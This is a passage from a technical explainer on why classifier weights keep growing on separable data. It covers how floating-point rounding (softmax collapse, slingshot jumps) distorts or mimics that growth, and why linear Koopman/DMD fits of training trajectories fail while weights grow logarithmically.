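Some networks reduce to the linear case. If the last layer's inputs stop changing and are separable, the linear theorem applies to that layer directly. Soudry and colleagues note that this can hold approximately when those inputs are normalised. In a network with RMSNorm after every hidden matrix, one would thus expect the output weights to grow like log t, rather than like a root of it. (The hidden matrices can lengthen as well, but through the perpendicular steps of scale-invariant weights.)

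Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, follow the entire training path of a two-layer linear model that treats each example's features as free parameters. They choose starting weights that keep the matrices' singular vectors fixed, so only the singular values change. The logits grow without bound, but the speed of change falls exponentially as they grow. From an unfavourable start, the normalised weights can therefore stay near a saddle point for an arbitrarily long time before leaving it. In an example with eight classes, three of the seven singular values started a thousand times smaller than the others. The distance from the final direction fell briefly and then rose for the rest of the plotted run, although it provably goes to zero eventually. Small random starting weights usually avoid these paths.

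### Adam and other normalised steps

Growth under gradient descent is slow because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. An optimiser that divides by the size of the gradient avoids this slowdown. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for exponential loss, normalised steps improve the margin's convergence rate from order 1/log t to order log t/√t. Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell while training a small image network on handwritten digits. After 9,000 epochs (passes through the data), the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which corresponds to margins above 1,800.

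In practice Adam adds a small constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, to the √v in its step. In the one-weight example, if the running averages keep up with the gradient g, each step is about ηg/(g + ε). The same integration as before now gives

w + ε exp(w) ≈ ηt

While exp(w) is far below 1/ε, the second term is negligible and the weight grows by η per step. Once w passes log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the default ε, the second term dominates and growth becomes logarithmic again.

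| Steps | Gradient descent, η = 1 | Gradient descent, η = 0.0001 | Adam, η = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 22.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 16.1 | 6.9 | 25.3 |

Adam's running averages lag behind the shrinking gradients. With the usual settings, v averages over roughly the last thousand steps, when the gradients were larger, so Adam's steps are smaller. In the linear phase, this slows growth by about 10% at η = 0.0001 and by more than half at η = 0.001.

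*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) analyses full-batch Adam with ε = 0 and learning rates that decay to zero. The loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates, so the weights must grow in proportion to that sum. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the sum grows like √t, far faster than log t. The weights also grow in a different direction, because Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest absolute weight instead of the Euclidean norm.

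*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) finds two phases of training when ε is positive, both with two classes and with several. At the crossover, the largest weight is about log(1/ε)/γ, where γ is now measured relative to the largest weight. The weights then take much longer to turn towards the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, because they are already large and grow slowly.

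In their experiments on synthetic data with 64 examples and 128 features, more than 83% of the gap between the two kinds of solution remained after the steps had become proportional to the gradient. A normal run can end before this crossover. With a learning rate of 0.001/√t, γ = 1 and the default ε, the summed learning rates take about 85 million steps to reach 18.4.

The final direction also depends on the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam with one example per step and no ε reaches the Euclidean maximum margin. For deep networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the norm goes to infinity under both optimisers in the settings it covers. (Muon evens out the singular values of each matrix update.)

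### Measured growth

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They used SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and recorded the norm of the last layer.

| Epoch | Last-layer norm | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
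| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2000 | 25.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm fits a logarithm reasonably well. A line fitted to the values at epochs 50 and 400 against the logarithm of the epoch predicts 25.5 at epoch 2000 and 27.7 at epoch 4000, while a line fitted to the same values against the epoch itself predicts 89 at epoch 4000. But the logarithmic forecast is sensitive to the points used, and fitting to epochs 50 and 200 gives 32.6 instead of 27.7. The training loss agrees less well with the theory. It fell by a factor of about 3,300 while the number of epochs rose by a factor of 80, a larger drop than the extra logarithmic factor for deep networks can explain. The network still misclassified some training images at epoch 400, and its features were presumably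 still changing, so the theorems did not strictly apply to much of this run.

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. Larger logits raise the loss on the examples the model still misclassifies. Soudry and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the validation loss grows at least like log t if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example. A rising validation loss can therefore result from weight growth rather than worse predictions.

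Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix Your Classifier*, replaced an image classifier's last layer with a fixed matrix and normalised the features entering it. Each logit was then a cosine between −1 and 1, multiplied by a single learned scale α, plus a bias. During training α grew logarithmically, much like the norm of an ordinary last layer. They applied weight decay to α, which would eventually have stopped this growth but had not done so by the end of the run. Fixing α at 1 or 10 gave similar validation accuracy, so the network did not need the growth to classify well.

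### Data that the model never fits exactly

A few wrong labels are enough to create a finite minimum. If one example in a thousand has the opposite label in the one-weight example, the loss is lowest at w = log(999) ≈ 6.9. With η = 1, the weight after 100 steps is about 4.5, compared with 4.6 without the wrong labels. After a million steps, it is 6.9 with the wrong labels and 13.8 without them. The relaxation time near the minimum is about 1,000 steps, and it lengthens as wrong labels become rarer. A short run with logarithmic growth therefore can't show whether the loss has a minimum at a larger weight.

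The log t theorem does not describe the pretraining of language models. The same words can be followed by different continuations, so growing confidence eventually raises a model's loss on some of them. A model large enough to memorise its training text could in principle still separate it, but pretraining normally ends long before that. For a million tokens, Lyu and Li's threshold is an average loss of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token, and typical pretraining losses are more than a million times larger. The theory can apply to a model fine-tuned on a small data set until it has memorised the answers.

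Partial separability can still make some of a language model's weights drift. If a vocabulary entry never occurs as the next token in the training data, lowering its logit slightly reduces the loss on every example. If the output layer has biases, the bias for that entry falls like −log t under gradient descent, even while the scale of the other logits settles. This drift may not show up in the overall norm, so it's worth tracking the output weights of rare and unused tokens separately.

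## Telling real weight growth from floating-point error

The growth rates in the previous section assume exact arithmetic. Computers round results to a fixed number of binary digits, and once a model is confident enough, this rounding changes the gradient. It can stop the growth of weights that should keep growing slowly, or make weights grow far faster than they would in exact arithmetic. The recorded trajectory alone does not show which of these happened.

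### Where the loss rounds to zero

With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. The same formula holds for more classes if m is the correct logit minus log Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum is over the wrong classes. Computing the loss directly requires adding exp(−m) to 1.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. The computer rounds to the nearest available number, so adding a positive number smaller than 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives exactly 1. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) shows that a format with b significant bits loses the term once m exceeds b ln 2. The last column of the table uses the number ranges in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019).

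| Format | Significant bits | exp(−m) vanishes when added to 1 | exp(−m) itself becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | m > 5.5 | m > about 90 |
| float16 | 11 | m > 7.6 | m > about 17 |
| float32 | 24 | m > 16.6 | m > about 103 |
| float64 | 53 | m > 36.7 | m > about 744 |

Between the two thresholds, part of the gradient is wrong. For example, the logits (9, −9, −9) with the first class correct have m = 17.3. The true loss is 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, but standard 32-bit code returns exactly zero. The gradient for the correct logit, p − 1, should be −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ but also comes out as zero. The gradients for the other two logits, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ each, remain nonzero because floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1. As a result, the three gradients don't sum to zero as they should.

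With many classes, the margin at which this starts depends on how the software adds up the exponentials. If 50,000 wrong classes share the same logit and the software sums their exponentials before adding 1, this starts at a margin of about 27.5. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each can be lost to rounding once the margin reaches 16.6.

How soon training reaches the threshold depends heavily on the optimiser. In the one-weight example, gradient descent with η = 1 reaches the bfloat16 threshold after about 260 steps but would need 17 million to reach the float32 threshold. Adam with η = 0.0001 reaches the float32 threshold in only about 170,000 steps. The threshold that applies depends on the precision of the loss calculation, which is often float32 even when the rest of the network runs in bfloat16.

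Rounding also affects the weights. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart, and an update smaller than half that gap leaves the weight unchanged. In the one-weight example with η = 1, updates become this small at w ≈ 14.6, after roughly two million steps, and a 32-bit weight then stops changing permanently. Rounding creates this apparent fixed point, since the loss has none. Adam mostly avoids this problem because it normalises its steps.

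### Softmax collapse and grokking

Researchers often study grokking, the jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, on small arithmetic tasks such as predicting (a + b) mod 113 from a and b. They split the 12,769 possible pairs into training and test data. With small training sets, grokking usually requires weight decay.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace much of this requirement to rounding. They call the loss of the small exponentials softmax collapse. They trained small networks without weight decay and counted the collapsed examples at each epoch. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed at chance. With larger training sets, it began to rise, then stopped once a large fraction of the examples had collapsed. Accuracy stopped rising later when they computed the softmax in float64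 than in float32, and earlier in float16. When they artificially removed the correct-class gradient from epoch 6,000 onward in a network that was in the middle of generalising, learning stopped in much the same way.

Collapse requires large logits. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network classified all its training examples correctly, its updates turned towards the direction that only scales up the logits, which they call naïve loss minimisation. In output layers, the cosine similarity between the update and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The theory of separable data predicts this growth, which rounding then cuts short.

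They tested one remedy for collapse and one for the growth. StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function s that grows only linearly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

For logits (9, −9, −9), StableMax's function s gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the loss is 0.02, far above the rounding limit. Networks with StableMax grokked on three standard tasks without weight decay. Their weight norms rose substantially as they grokked, which shows that grokking does not require a falling norm.

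StableMax solves the rounding problem but makes the weights grow faster. Take two classes with logits w and −w. For large w, the StableMax loss is about 1/w², so continuous gradient descent gives w ≈ (8ηt)^(1/4). With η = 1, w is about 53 after a million steps, compared with about 7.6 under ordinary softmax.

The other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that is parallel to the weights:

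g⊥ = g − (⟨θ, g⟩ / ⟨θ, θ⟩) θ

For weights (3, 4) and gradient (−1, −1), subtracting the gradient's component along the weights gives (−0.16, 0.12), which is perpendicular to the weights. In a homogeneous network, this removes the direction that rescales the logits. Gradient descent with this change reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations on a modular arithmetic task. On modular addition, the Adam version grokked faster than the best weight decay setting tested. As with scale-invariant weights, perpendicular steps still lengthen the weights slightly, so the norm can keep growing slowly.

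The results were mixed on less specialised tasks. The image networks were ResNet-18 models, and the language model was GPT-2 small. The table shows top-5 accuracy for the language model.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

StableMax lost 3.4 points on ImageNet and 8.6 on WikiText, so it is more useful for testing whether collapse matters than as a general replacement for softmax.

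### When rounding makes weights grow

Softmax collapse can also speed up weight growth. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) described networks trained with Adam and no weight decay in which the weight norm grew quickly, the loss suddenly jumped, and the cycle repeated. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that rounding in the loss causes this cycle.

In their explanation, rounding breaks the rule that gradients sum to zero across the classes, which otherwise keeps the class average of the output weights fixed under plain gradient descent. After collapse the following happens, where r is the total probability on wrong classes, K is the number of classes and h̄ is the average feature vector entering the output layer:

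1. The correct logit's gradient is zero, while the wrong logits' gradients are positive and sum to r.
2. The class average of the output weights, W̄, therefore moves by −(ηr/K)h̄ per step.
3. Once W̄ is nonzero, the gradient on the features contains the term rW̄, which moves h̄ by −ηrW̄ per step.
4. Each movement strengthens the other. W̄ and h̄ end up pointing in opposite directions, and both grow by the factor 1 + ηr/√K per step.
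5. Examples with more probability on wrong classes move faster, so examples of the same class spread apart. Eventually, some fall back below the rounding threshold and their correct-class gradient reappears.
6. Adam's running average of squared gradients has become tiny by then, so the returning gradient produces a very large step and the loss jumps.

In one worked estimate, the average gradient signal is 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the jump and the returning signal is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With η = 0.001, Adam then moves weights by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Liu and colleagues measured updates clustered around that size at a jump, up from about 10⁻⁵ beforehand.

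The exponential growth in the fourth step needs very large effective step sizes. With η = 0.001, r = 3 × 10⁻⁸ and ten classes, W̄ and h̄ grow by only about one part in 10¹¹ per step. But Adam divides by √v + ε, so when gradients are tiny its effective learning rate can approach η/ε, or 100,000 with the default ε. At that rate W̄ and h̄ double about every 730 steps. Consistent with this, when Liu and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 once the loss reached zero, they saw a jump at about the same epoch as with Adam.

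The derivation assumes balanced classes, features that have almost converged to one point per class, and an r that changes slowly. Several experiments test the explanation more directly:

- Computing only the loss in float64, with the weights still in float32, removed the jumps.
- Subtracting the average logit gradient, which makes the gradients sum to zero again, also removed them.
- Limiting the logit range so that no exponential could underflow to zero did not remove them. This rules out underflow as the cause.
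- Batch normalisation directly before the output layer, which removes h̄, eliminated the jumps. Layer normalisation in the same place made them start earlier.
- Across five seeds each, all 20 runs on CIFAR-10 with four architectures had jumps. ResNet-18 had none, and its r kept falling quickly, which the theory says should prevent exponential growth.

Most of these runs use full batches and no weight decay, the conditions under which collapse is most likely. With a batch size of 256, a convolutional network showed no jumps, but about half its examples had collapsed after a million steps, and its logits grew rapidly. Subtracting W̄, or putting batch normalisation before the output layer, slowed this late growth substantially.

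In a language model with 110 million parameters, removing the rounding error instead made the logits grow more. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 when the loss was computed in float32 and 498 in float64. About 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens in each step had exactly zero loss, mostly in predictable phrases. Liu and colleagues attribute the growth to uneven word frequencies, which give the output weights a large average even in exact arithmetic, and suggest that rounding partly held it back. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) also links logit growth to this average, because the mean logit is the product of the average output vector and the features. It proposes keeping the output vectors centred around zero.

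Growth in W̄ only shifts all the logits by the same amount, so it can increase the weight norm and the mean logit without making the model more confident. It helps to split the output weights into W̄ and the remainder before measuring how fast each grows.

### A corrected softmax and cross-entropy

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, change the formula instead of the precision. When the correct logit is the largest, the calculation is:

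1. Subtract the correct logit from each wrong logit, exponentiate, and add the results to get s. This sum leaves out the correct class, so it contains no 1.
2. Compute the loss as log1p(s), a standard function that evaluates log(1 + s) accurately when s is tiny.
3. Compute the correct logit's gradient as −s/(1 + s) instead of 1/(1 + s) − 1.

For (9, −9, −9), s is 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, and both the loss and the gradient come out right. Blanchard and colleagues had already recommended log1p for the loss in 2019, but considered it safe to form 1 + s when computing probabilities. That is safe for the probabilities themselves, because an error of 3 × 10⁻⁸ hardly matters in a number close to 1. But subtracting 1 to get the gradient leaves an error as large as the gradient itself.

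Barron and colleagues compared the alternatives by training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31 with AdamW and a decay coefficient of 1.

| Loss | Test accuracy, Adam ε = 10⁻⁸ | Final m | Test accuracy, Adam ε = 10⁻¹² | Final m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, float32 | 94.3% | 13.0 | 96.4% | 15.1 |
| Standard, float64 | 100.0% | 17.9 | 100.0% | 27.4 |
| Corrected, float32 | 100.0% | 17.9 | 99.6% | 27.4 |
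| Gradients shifted to sum to zero, float32 | 97.9% | 17.0 | 48.9% | 18.9 |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3% | 3,200 | 95.6% | 5,661 |

The corrected version in float32 closely matches the standard one in float64. Shifting the gradients so that they sum to zero prevents jumps, but after collapse the correct logit gets only 1/K of the gradient it should have, and training stalls.

With weight decay, m settled near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the default ε. That is just above the float32 threshold, so in standard code m reaches the threshold before it settles. For ε of 10⁻⁷ or more, m settles below the threshold and there are no jumps. Without weight decay, m kept rising under the corrected loss too, because the correction removes the rounding error but the weights still have no finite value at which to settle on separable data.

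Rounding error can be especially harmful without weight decay. On another arithmetic task, a jump at about step 1,250 cut test accuracy from 61% to 23% with the standard loss, while accuracy went on to reach 85% with the corrected loss.

A related error occurs in distillation, where a student network learns to match a teacher's probabilities. If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, its gradient should be zero. But standard code computes the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways before subtracting them, which leaves a small nonzero gradient. Adam amplifies this gradient, and in bfloat16 the student drifted away from the teacher and lost accuracy. A second corrected function, which uses the difference between the two sets of logits, prevented the drift.

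The revised code for the correction is safer to use than the first published version, which Maaz tested with automatically generated inputs. That version returned invalid gradients when every logit except the largest was effectively minus infinity. This happens routinely in language models, where attention masks out future tokens. Using log1p(s) directly fixes the problem, and Barron and colleagues have since corrected their code. They note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

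### Rounding outside the loss

Even when the loss is computed exactly, rounding errors elsewhere in the network can make weights grow. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) studied a GPT-2 model whose loss exploded after several thousand steps. It used bfloat16 and flash attention, a memory-saving way of computing attention, with no weight decay. Rounding errors in the attention output were consistently biased in one direction, so their effects on the weights accumulated instead of cancelling. The largest singular values of some query matrices in the second layer grew abnormally. Computing the attention output in float32, with everything else unchanged, made training stable.

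### Checking a run

The following checks separate growth that the loss function causes from growth or stagnation that rounding causes.

1. Recompute the loss in higher precision. Load a saved checkpoint, convert its logits to float64, and compare the loss and logit gradients with the originals. Check that each example's gradients sum to nearly zero. If m exceeds 36.7, use the corrected formula, since float64 fails there too. Then continue training from the checkpoint with both versions of the loss and the same batches. For a small network, also try the whole forward and backward pass in higher precision, which can reveal errors like those in flash attention.
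2. Count zero gradients. Record the fraction of examples whose loss or correct-class gradient is exactly zero, and the fraction of weights that an update leaves unchanged. Do this throughout the run, because a jump can temporarily bring examples out of collapse.
3. Compare the growth with the log t prediction. Remove W̄ from the output weights and plot the remaining norm against the logarithm of the summed learning rates. Under gradient descent on separable data with fixed features, the late part should be close to a straight line. Under Adam, faster growth does not by itself indicate rounding until m nears log(1/ε).
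4. Blame the loss function only if the growth persists in higher precision and roughly follows the predicted rate for that optimiser.

Truong (2026) applied such a check in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, which holds a network's weight norm at chosen values and measures when it groks. At a norm of 62, no examples had collapsed, and grokking took about 12,750 steps in float32 and 12,160 in float64. At a norm of 68, 31% of examples had collapsed in float32. The network grokked after about 25,400 steps in float32 but had not grokked after 60,000 in float64. Truong excluded the affected runs when fitting the relationship between norm and grokking time. Collapse sped up grokking here but prevented it in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

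Comparing float32 with float64 requires several random seeds, because a single pair of runs can differ for reasons unrelated to collapse. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) changed only the number of processor threads, or moved training from a CPU to a GPU, in networks with 12,000 parameters. This changed which seeds grokked but had no detectable effect on how many did, across 300 and 100 pairs of runs respectively.

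| What happens in higher precision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Growth slows, or the loss jumps disappear | Rounding was driving the growth |
| Weights that had stopped begin to grow again | Collapse or lost updates had imitated a fixed point |
| Growth continues at the predicted rate | The loss function has no minimum at finite weights |
| Growth continues or speeds up, mainly in W̄ | Uneven class frequencies, as in language models |

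## Why linear models of the trajectory fail while weights grow

Even when weights keep growing in higher precision, the growth looks mild over a short stretch of training. In the one-weight example with η = 1, the weight is about 6.9 at step 1,000 and rises by about 0.001 per step. Over the next hundred steps, the growth slows so little that a linear model matches the weight to within 0.01. Extended by 100,000 steps, the same kind of model can predict a weight above ten million, while the true value is about 11.5.

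### The Koopman operator and its eigenvalues

Suppose the state of a system is x, such as the list of a network's weights, and one step turns x into F(x). An observable is any number computed from the state, for instance one weight, the square of a weight, or the loss. The Koopman operator U takes an observable g and returns the value that g will have one step later:

(Ug)(x) = g(F(x))

U is linear even if F is not, because adding two observables and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then adding them. But U acts on infinitely many observables, so in general no finite matrix represents it exactly.

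If one step only multiplies an observable φ by a number μ, then φ is an eigenfunction of U and μ is its Koopman eigenvalue. Each step multiplies the single weight θ from the first section by 0.9, so θ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9, and θ² is another with eigenvalue 0.81. *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) proves that the product of two eigenfunctions is always an eigenfunction, and that its eigenvalue is the product of theirs.

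For many systems, one can write an observable as a sum of eigenfunctions. Its value after n steps is then

g(xₙ) = c₁μ₁ⁿφ₁(x₀) + c₂μ₂ⁿφ₂(x₀) + …

The coefficients c are the Koopman modes. For g = 3θ + 2θ², the formula gives 3 × 0.9ⁿθ₀ + 2 × 0.81ⁿθ₀². As with the eigenvalues of the training map, |μ| determines whether a term fades or grows. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs and describe oscillations. Plots of eigenvalues therefore show the unit circle, the set of complex numbers with |μ| = 1. Oscillations inside the circle fade and those outside it grow. (Chaotic systems need a further term that no such sum can replace.)

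### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates the eigenvalues from recorded data:

1. Record the state at successive steps as columns of numbers x₀, x₁, …, x_T.
2. Put the columns x₀ to x_{T−1} side by side in a matrix Z, and the columns x₁ to x_T in a matrix Z′.
3. Find the matrix A that minimises ‖Z′ − AZ‖², the sum of squared one-step errors. The solution is A = Z′Z†, where Z† is the pseudo-inverse of Z. If ZZᵀ is invertible, this equals Z′Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹.
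4. Compute the eigenvalues of A, which serve as estimates of the Koopman eigenvalues. To forecast n steps ahead, multiply the last state by A n times.

With one recorded quantity, A is a single number, Σxₜ₊₁xₜ / Σxₜ². For the sequence 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, this is 2.219/2.466 = 0.9, the ratio between successive terms. The rule xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ always has 0 as a fixed point. Adding a row of ones to the data allows a different fixed point, because the rule becomes xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + b with an offset b.

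A network usually has far more weights than there are snapshots, so the matrix A can normally reproduce every recorded step exactly. A tiny error on those steps is therefore little evidence that the model is right. In practice, analysts compress the snapshots to a few main directions with a singular value decomposition before fitting A.

Extended DMD applies the same formula to a longer list of observables, such as squares and products of the weights. The forecast is exact if the list is invariant, meaning that one step turns every observable in it into a linear combination of observables in the same list. Adding more observables can make matters worse. Mezić and colleagues give an example with two variables, in which the first shrinks by the factor 0.9 and the second follows a nonlinear rule:

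| Observables in the list | Worst-case relative error for one step |
|---|---|
| 1, x₁, x₁² | 0% |
| 1, x₁, x₂, x₁² | 4.8% |
| 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² | 82.3% |

Errors also build up over several steps if the list is not invariant. For example, the forecast of x₁² may no longer equal the square of the forecast of x₁, and then no state can match both forecasts.

### Two linear fits to a growing weight

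The one-weight example follows the rule w ← w + s(w), where s(w) = η/(1 + exp(w)) is the size of the step. No linear combination of 1 and w equals s(w), so the list {1, w} is not invariant. A linear fit still works over a short window, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval.

**With an offset.** Over a short window, the fitted line wₜ₊₁ = awₜ + b is the tangent to the curve w + s(w). Its slope is

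a = 1 + s′(w) = 1 − η exp(w)/(1 + exp(w))²

The fitted line has a fixed point where its predicted step is zero. The predicted step is s(w) now and falls by 1 − a for each unit that the weight rises, so the distance to the fixed point is

s(w)/(1 − a) = (1 + exp(w))/exp(w) = 1 + exp(−w)

The learning rate cancels, so for any weight above about 5, the fit predicts a limit almost exactly 1 above the current weight. At step 1,000 the weight is 6.905 and the predicted limit is 7.91, which the true weight passes near step 2,700. A new fit at step 10,000, where the weight is 9.21, predicts a limit of 10.21.

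Without an offset, the fitted rule is wₜ₊₁ = awₜ, so a = 1 + s(w)/w. With a step of 0.001002 and a weight of 6.905, a is 1.000145. The rule makes each step proportional to the weight, so the predicted steps grow with the weight, whereas the real steps shrink. After 100,000 more steps, the predicted weight is 6.905 × 1.000145¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 million.

| Step | True weight | Fit with an offset | Fit without an offset |
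|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.01 |
| 2,000 | 7.60 | 7.54 | 7.98 |
| 11,000 | 9.31 | 7.91 | 29.5 |
| 101,000 | 11.52 | 7.91 | about 14 million |

Taking snapshots further apart does not fix the problem. A linear model with an offset, fitted to the weights at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, predicts a limit of 8.58, but the true weight passes that value near step 5,300.

Both fits fail because, in the long run, a linear model can only settle at a fixed point, oscillate, or grow steadily or exponentially. The true weight has no fixed point, and it grows logarithmically, which is slower than either kind of growth. A finite sum of exponentials either stays bounded or grows at least in proportion to t, and a logarithm does neither. An exact match requires infinitely many exponentials, with relaxation times of every length. Adding more modes to a fit delays the error but does not remove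 it.

The fitted eigenvalue also depends on when one measures it. At step t, the slope a in the fit with an offset is about 1 − 1/t, which is 0.99 at step 100 and 0.9999 at step 10,000. The corresponding relaxation time is about t steps, so the fit always implies that the process will take about as long to finish as it has already run. The fitted eigenvalue drifts towards 1 for as long as training runs, whereas near a stable fixed point repeated fits would give about the same value.

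Under Adam, a linear fit can be accurate for much longer before it fails. In the earlier Adam example with η = 0.0001, the weight rises by almost exactly η per step until it nears 18.4. Extending that line from step 100,000 to step 10 million gives a weight of 1,000, but the true value is about 25.

Whether a linear model fails on a real network depends partly on which weights the analyst records together. A weight that has stopped moving supplies an offset, as the row of ones does, even if the analyst did not add that row. Weight growth can also dominate the data, as in the softmax networks of Hoover and colleagues, where weight decay cut the share of weights with a linear trend from 99.5% to 3.4%.

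### A quantity that does follow a linear rule

The trouble lies in fitting the weight itself. Let y = exp(w), again with η = 1. From the starting weight of 0, the first step raises y by 0.65. At step 1,000 the increase is 0.9995 per step, and at step 10,000 it is 0.99995. The rule for y is therefore almost exactly

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η

As a linear map on the pair (y, 1), this has the matrix

A = [1 η; 0 1]

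where the semicolon separates the rows. Both of its eigenvalues are 1, but it has only one independent eigenvector. Multiplying the matrix by itself n times gives [1 nη; 0 1], so y grows in proportion to n even though no eigenvalue exceeds 1. Mezić (2017), in *Koopman Operator Spectrum and Data Analysis*, derives the general form: a repeated eigenvalue μ that lacks a full set of eigenvectors produces terms such as nμⁿ and n²μⁿ as well as μⁿ.

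From step 1,000, where y is 997, the rule forecasts y ≈ 100,997 after 100,000 more steps. Taking the logarithm gives w = 11.52, which matches the true value to two decimals. Fitting the slope instead of fixing it at 1 gives a slope of 1.0000005 and a forecast of w = 11.55. Logarithmic growth therefore makes linear fits to the weight fail, but it doesn't contradict Koopman theory, which guarantees that suitable observables exist. DMD on raw weights does not search for them. In this example the right observable follows from the step formula, but in a deep network nobody knows it in advance.

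A repeated eigenvalue is also delicate to estimate. If the recorded data contain the constant only approximately, the fit may replace the 0 in the matrix with a small number ε. With η = 1, the eigenvalues become 1 ± √ε. An error of one in a million then moves them by one in a thousand:

- For ε = 10⁻⁶, they are 1.001 and 0.999, which suggests one growing and one fading mode.
- For ε = −10⁻⁶, they are 1 ± 0.001i, a complex pair just outside the unit circle, which suggests a slow oscillation that gradually grows.

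An eigenvalue inside the unit circle describes decay and one outside it describes exponential growth, but neither fits a quantity that rises by the same amount at every step. So when eigenvalues lie very close to 1, whether they fall inside or outside the unit circle is weak evidence about stability.

### Topological conjugacy and its fixed-point condition

Redman and colleagues, who treat two training runs as equivalent if their Koopman eigenvalues match, define equivalence through topological conjugacy. Two maps T₁ and T₂ are conjugate if an invertible, continuous translation h turns the trajectories of one into those of the other:

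h(T₁(x)) = T₂(h(x)) for every x

This ignores differences that do not matter, such as the order of a network's hidden units. Loss curves are a poor substitute because two runs can have different losses but equivalent dynamics, or the same losses but different dynamics.

Eigenvalues are a reliable guide to conjugacy only if the translation between the two systems is smooth in both directions, as Redman and colleagues assume. Such a translation leaves the eigenvalues at a fixed point unchanged, but other translations can change them. For example, for x ≥ 0, h(x) = x² translates the map x → x/2 into the map x → x/4, because h(x/2) = h(x)/4. The eigenvalues of these maps at the fixed point 0 are 0.5 and 0.25. They can differ because the reverse translation, √x, is not smooth at 0.

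The method relies on a theorem that two maps, each in the basin of attraction of a stable fixed point (the set of starting points that lead to it), are conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues are equal. The restriction to basins matters because equal eigenvalues do not imply conjugacy in general. Mezić recounts that von Neumann and Kolmogorov showed this with counterexamples that had continuous or mixed spectra.

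The one-weight example shows how eigenvalues lose their meaning without a fixed point. If we treat its steps as continuous, the quantity Q = w + exp(w) rises by exactly η per step, so one step multiplies exp(cQ) by exp(cη) for any number c. Every positive number is therefore an eigenvalue of this system, and the exact eigenvalues can't distinguish one run from another. Runs with learning rates of 1 and 0.5 are conjugate, since halving Q turns the first into the second. Yet DMD with an offset gives an eigenvalue of 0.999 at step 1,000 and 0.9999 at step 10,000 of a single run. Comparing these two values would wrongly suggest that the run's dynamics at the two steps are not equivalent.

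Mezić and colleagues write that one can check for equivalence from data alone, without knowing the geometry of the loss landscape. But the theorem requires knowing whether the landscape leads both runs to a stable fixed point. For softmax classifiers without weight decay, that depends on whether the data are separable.

### What the experiments found

Redman and colleagues first tested the method on two optimisation algorithms that theory had already shown to be conjugate, online mirror descent and online gradient descent. They ran each for 100 steps from 25 starting points. For contrast, they ran the bisection method, which repeatedly halves an interval and should not be conjugate to either.

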